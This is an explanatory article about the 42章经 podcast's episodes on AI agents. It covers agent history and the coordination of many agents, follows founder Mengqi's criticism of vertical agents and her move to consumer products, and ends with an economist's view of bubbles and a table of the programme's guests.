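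tw93.fun notes that many products labelled "agent" are workflows by this test, and that a workflow is the better choice for some tasks. Investors had reason to care about the difference. In 2026 a guest on Qu's programme complained, according to notes that traeai reproduces, that many agents for a single industry were just scenery for investors.

Agents existed before 2025. In the spring of 2023, programmers ran GPT-4 in a loop and told it to plan and carry out its own tasks, but it kept repeating itself without making progress. Reflexion, a method from the same year, was meant to help such systems learn from failure. The model writes down what went wrong and reads the note before its next attempt. *LLM Agent Foundations*, a set of notes for job interviews, points out that this is not reinforcement learning (RL), because the model's parameters stay the same. Developers used RL to train later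 models to reason at length, and also trained them to use tools.

Function calling is the usual way to give a model tools. The developer describes each tool to the model, with its name and the information it needs. To look up a company, the model writes a short structured request, perhaps "search_company" with the name "Sheet0". Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), published in November 2024, standardises the connection to tools, so that developers don't have to write a new one for each tool.

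For the investor's table, this could mean 200 separate requests, with every result passing through the model. An agent that writes code can instead use a short program to go through all 200 companies. If the program stops at the 37th, the agent reads the error message, corrects the code and carries on. It can also make tools that its developers didn't provide.

An article on Tencent Cloud traces this idea to CodeAct, a 2024 paper in which Wang Xingyao of the University of Illinois and his colleagues had models act by writing Python code. CodeAct inspired Manus, which did not use MCP. In November 2025, seven months after Qu's conversation with Wang Wenfeng, Anthropic itself recommended that agents write code to use MCP tools instead of calling each one directly.

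## 2026: founders' doubts, and who speaks on the programme

In April 2025 Qu and Wang Wenfeng were still working out what an agent is. A year later Qu interviewed a founder who goes by RC, runs Slock.ai and builds with 40 agents. 42章经 published the interview on 23 April 2026 as *用 Agent 动力学,和 40 个 Agents 一起为「人 + AI」做产品* (2026) ("Using agent dynamics to build products for 'people + AI' with 40 agents"). Judging by the title, agents help make the product and also belong to the teams of people and agents it is meant for. "Agent dynamics" may be a play on group dynamics, the psychologists' term for how people behave in groups.

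When people and agents share work, a person often sets the goal and judges the result, while one agent splits the goal into pieces, others each write the code for a piece, and others test it. Coordination gets harder quickly as the team grows. Five agents that can all message one another form 10 pairs, while 40 form 780. Putting one of the 40 in charge reduces the links to 39, but then its misunderstandings reach everyone. The person also has to read the agents' work, and five minutes a day on each of 40 agents adds up to three hours and twenty minutes.

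This may partly answer a question from Qu's next known interview with a founder: if AI was already so good at coding, why did so few products come out?

### Mengqi's year

That founder was Mengqi (梦琪), who left ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to start invoko.ai. In 42章经's *An AI Founder's Vanity, Posturing, and the Peak of Ignorance*, published by mid-June 2026, Qu introduces her as typical of the most popular kind of founder in recent years. She had the ByteDance background, a glamorous team, a good story about agents and a lot of funding, then changed direction repeatedly as the technology developed. According to traeai's *Invocal*, she began with a vertical agent, one built for a single industry or profession, that handled influencer marketing. She later moved to a consumer product called CLICK.

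In February or March 2026 she thought she must be crazy to be making software at all. If a model can write a program on request, a customer may not need to buy one.

The "peak of ignorance" in the title comes from a popular diagram in which a beginner's confidence rises sharply, collapses into a "valley of despair" and slowly recovers. People usually credit the diagram to the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger, though their 1999 paper doesn't contain the curve. According to Mengqi, founders are closest to the peak just after they have raised money, when vanity and an attractive story can lead them to overlook what the business and its users need.

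She was just as hard on her industry. She said it has many "scam companies" and that many vertical agents exist for show, to impress investors. She compared the slogan "XX is dead, XX lives forever" to a novel on Tomato, ByteDance's app for free and often formulaic fiction. Qu found her frankness exhilarating but worried for her, and jokingly wondered whether she cared about anyone left in the industry.

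Her own company had raised money on such a story, so she knows how founders tell one. Her account is good evidence about her own company, but we can't tell from it how many others are mostly for show.

A second AI start-up founder's account of six months of work, *Open-Sourcing My Mistakes* (2026), helps explain the charge. The founder chose to build a vertical agent, reasoning that big companies would win the market for general ones, but now attributes about 10 percent of that decision to fear of competition disguised as analysis. The founder adds that founders who are good at analysis can mistake a theory that explains the market for evidence that anyone will pay. Investors hear the theory long before there are any sales to check it against.

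### Two problems with vertical agents

About seventeen minutes into the episode, Mengqi described two structural dilemmas of vertical agents. traeai's *什么是 42章经* ("What is 42章经") lists three difficulties from a blogger's long post about her year: customers want different things, the product is easy to copy, and the company ends up selling software as a service (SaaS), ordinary business software that customers rent and use online. The first two are probably Mengqi's dilemmas and the third is their result. The wording may not be hers, because traeai writes its summaries with AI and this one wrongly places her start-up inside ByteDance.

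Suppose a company sells an agent that finds influencers, writes to them and agrees a price. One customer is a marketing specialist who wants to filter candidates by audience, approve every message and export a report. Another is a founder with no marketing staff, who wants the agent to sign twenty influencers without asking any questions. The company could add buttons and dashboards for the specialist, but older marketing software already has them. The founder needs an agent that gets things right without supervision.

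The essayist found the same split between people who did the daily work, who asked for clear workflows and more buttons, and founders, who wanted to state a goal and receive the result. After listing the first group's requests, the essayist realised that they described five-year-old SaaS products. The start-up was adding SaaS to its AI, while established companies already had the SaaS and were adding AI.

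Unsupervised work is hard for agents because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes a ten-step task without a mistake only 60 percent of the time. At 98 percent a step, it does so 82 percent of the time. When the essayist compared the two, a fixed workflow was more accurate than an agent. The company chose the agent anyway, betting that it would improve with each new model while a workflow would stay as good as its programmers had made it. The arithmetic supports the bet over several years, but a company has to survive until then. In hindsight, the essayist thought the choice had ruled out large business customers, who want predictable results.

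The second problem is that rivals can quickly copy a successful agent, because start-ups mostly use the same few models. The essayist expected OpenAI to need only three months to enter a promising field. The obvious defence is to add features that make the product inconvenient to leave, such as stored records, reports and approval steps. The specialist already wanted these features, so both problems push the company towards SaaS.

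Mengqi also listed over-serving professional users among her mistakes. Their advice is dangerous because it is so helpful and specific, down to which button is missing. The essayist refused most of their requests but after six months still had not secured what the essay calls a starting point. Rejecting SaaS therefore did not solve the problem, at least for that company.

### The case for vertical agents

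But the same essay also contains much of the best case for such companies. A small company can send someone to learn how a dental clinic schedules its patients or which rules apply to a merchant selling abroad, which the makers of general models will not do. The essayist's example is Meituan, which beat thousands of other group-buying sites partly by building a system that let merchants see their accounts in real time and withdraw money whenever they liked. Customers never saw this system, and few rivals bothered to build one.

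Price is another advantage. The essayist suggests basing the price on an employee's salary instead of charging a $20 monthly subscription. If an employee costs $60,000 a year and an agent does a quarter of the job, the work is worth up to $15,000 a year to the employer, compared with $240 for the subscription. A company charging such prices doesn't need many customers. The essayist cites Lovable, whose AI builds apps from written descriptions, as earning $200 million a year from 180,000 paying users, and estimates that 10,000 heavy users could support a business with $20 million in annual revenue.

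The estimate is optimistic. Lovable's figures work out to about $1,100 per user, so 10,000 users would bring in $11 million at that rate. Lovable also serves anyone who wants an app, so it is better evidence for small teams than for vertical products. And a company can charge close to a salary for its agent only until a competitor copies it and charges half as much.

Meituan's success is encouraging but unusual. By the essay's own figures, 96 percent of about 5,000 group-buying companies failed once funding ran out. Good merchant accounts may have saved Meituan, but most companies that enter an obvious market fail.

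Harvey, an American company that sells AI to law firms, offers more direct evidence. It announced in August 2025 that it had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue. Lawyers already check one another's drafts, so they can catch many of an agent's errors before a client sees them, and law firms ask for broadly similar things. Mengqi's objections are strongest where customers want different things and nobody checks the work. They don't rule out every vertical agent, and influencer marketing may have been an especially bad place to start. She counted choosing the wrong setting among her mistakes.

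### From companies to consumers

Mengqi decided that selling to companies ("to B" in Chinese business shorthand) was not worth a founder's effort. traeai's summary gives two reasons, a lack of user feedback and a business model that could not last. In influencer marketing, for example, a manager signs a yearly contract for software that other staff use, so the maker may learn that they dislike it only when the contract comes up for renewal, whereas the maker of a consumer app can see the next day that a dissatisfied user has stopped opening it.

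She was also disillusioned with American start-ups after seeing what she called the antics of those that sell to companies. This is a broad judgement of a large industry, and she had already left that side of the business when she made it.

She argued that a product has value for consumers if it does just one thing. A single-purpose product also avoids the split between the specialist and the founder, because people who want something else can use another app.

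She described two ways for AI software to make money. The first, "large R operations", takes its name from Chinese online games, where a "big R" is a player who spends heavily (R stands for renminbi, the Chinese currency). A few such customers pay for everybody else. The second is the gym model, in which many people subscribe and most rarely use the product.

The gym model suits AI because the company pays for computing power each time someone uses the product. Suppose 100 people pay $20 a month, and ten heavy users cost the company $100 each while the other 90 cost $2 each. The company takes in $2,000 and spends $1,180. If all 100 become heavy users, it spends $10,000. A founder with this model therefore wants customers to like the product but not use it too much, which is in tension with Mengqi's insistence on real needs.

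She also asked whether a productivity tool could give its users emotional value, and said that Steam, the online computer game store, had given her ideas.

By the end of the conversation she was speaking optimistically about software, saying that she respected it more as AI got better at coding. She did not want to call anything "the world's first". She compared her change of direction to moving between exam questions: her last product had been a proof question, and now she wanted a real short-answer question. In a proof question the student is given the conclusion and has to find a way to reach it, much as a founder might work backwards from a market that investors already believe in.

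Mengqi's objection about copying applies to consumer products too, perhaps more strongly. The essayist points out that Instagram copied Snapchat's Stories exactly, and that AI has no equivalent of the smartphone, which brought roughly a billion new people online, so AI products compete for people who already have plenty of apps. The essayist sees taste and community as almost the only defences left, and neither is easy to plan. Mengqi had her own consumer product to promote when she recommended the consumer market. Moving there gave her quicker feedback and freed her from demanding business customers, but competitors can still copy her product.

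### A professor on bubbles

Qu continued to cover investing, and by 13 June 2026 he had interviewed Zhu Ning (朱宁), an economist who studies bubbles. Zhu is a professor at the Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance (SAIF), whose page *Herr Zhu und die ZOMBIES* lists his doctorate from Yale and his research on behavioural finance, the study of how psychology affects investors. His 2016 book, *China's Guaranteed Bubble*, argues that investors and lenders took dangerous risks because they expected the Chinese government to rescue them. A lender who believes the state will repay failed loans has little reason to check whether borrowers can repay them.

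The episode's title refers to four necessary but not sufficient conditions for a bubble. An investor can therefore rule out a bubble if any condition is missing, but finding all four is only a warning sign. According to traeai, the conditions include three weaknesses of human behaviour.

Suppose ten of 100 markets are bubbles, and all ten meet the four conditions, as do 30 of the other 90. A market that meets all four then has a ten in 40, or 25 percent, chance of being a bubble. That is well above the initial 10 percent, but an investor who sold every such market as a bubble would still be wrong three times in four.

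Zhu discussed signs that a market is near its peak, but said that nobody can predict a bubble exactly and that investors should look to long-term value. In *Why we are forever blowing bubbles*, an earlier newspaper commentary about Chinese housing, he admitted that many conversations with Nobel laureates had left him without a clear answer. He explained that in a bubble, rising prices themselves persuade investors that prices will keep rising.

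The idea applies to AI shares as much as to flats. However, traeai, a site that selects material about AI, tags the episode with economics, investment, bubbles and behavioural economics, but not AI. A listener who had followed 42章经 since its venture capital days would have found the subject familiar.

### Who speaks, and about what

Public listings show seven episodes of the podcast, from December 2023 to June 2026. They are a small part of the programme, whose 48th guest was Mengqi.

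| Date | Guest | Work | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mo Jielin | Family offices | The economy, AI and reasons for optimism |
| March 2025 | Mo Jielin | Family offices | Shares after DeepSeek |
| April 2025 | Wu Yi | Research at Tsinghua and Ant Group | Reinforcement learning |
| April 2025 | Wang Wenfeng | Founder of Sheet0 | What an agent is |
| April 2026 | RC | Founder of Slock.ai | Building products with 40 agents |
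| By June 2026 | Mengqi | Founder of invoko.ai | Vertical agents and consumer software |
| By June 2026 | Zhu Ning | Professor of finance | Bubbles |

The six guests are three founders, two academics and Mo, the only one confirmed to have appeared twice. None of the six runs a venture fund, which is surprising for an outlet that developed around venture capital, though many of the other guests may run one.

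New guests seem to have appeared less often. Sixteen appeared in the fourteen months between Wu Yi's episode and Mengqi's, a little over one a month, down from about three every two months. Qu may have published less often or invited more people back.

None of the seven episodes is mainly about AI safety, regulation, alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work). Two episodes touch on these subjects. Qu's outline of the conversation with Wu includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to align models, but as a step in the history of reinforcement learning. Qu and Mo discussed American limits on chip sales as a question for shareholders.

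Finding no episodes about safety among these seven is weak evidence about the rest of the programme. If one episode in ten were about safety, a random selection of seven would include none 48 percent of the time. We also can't tell from this count what Qu thinks about the risks of AI.

Only one of the 72 entries in the *AI Reading List* mentions safety. In that entry, 42章经 describes Lilian Weng as working on safety and alignment at OpenAI.
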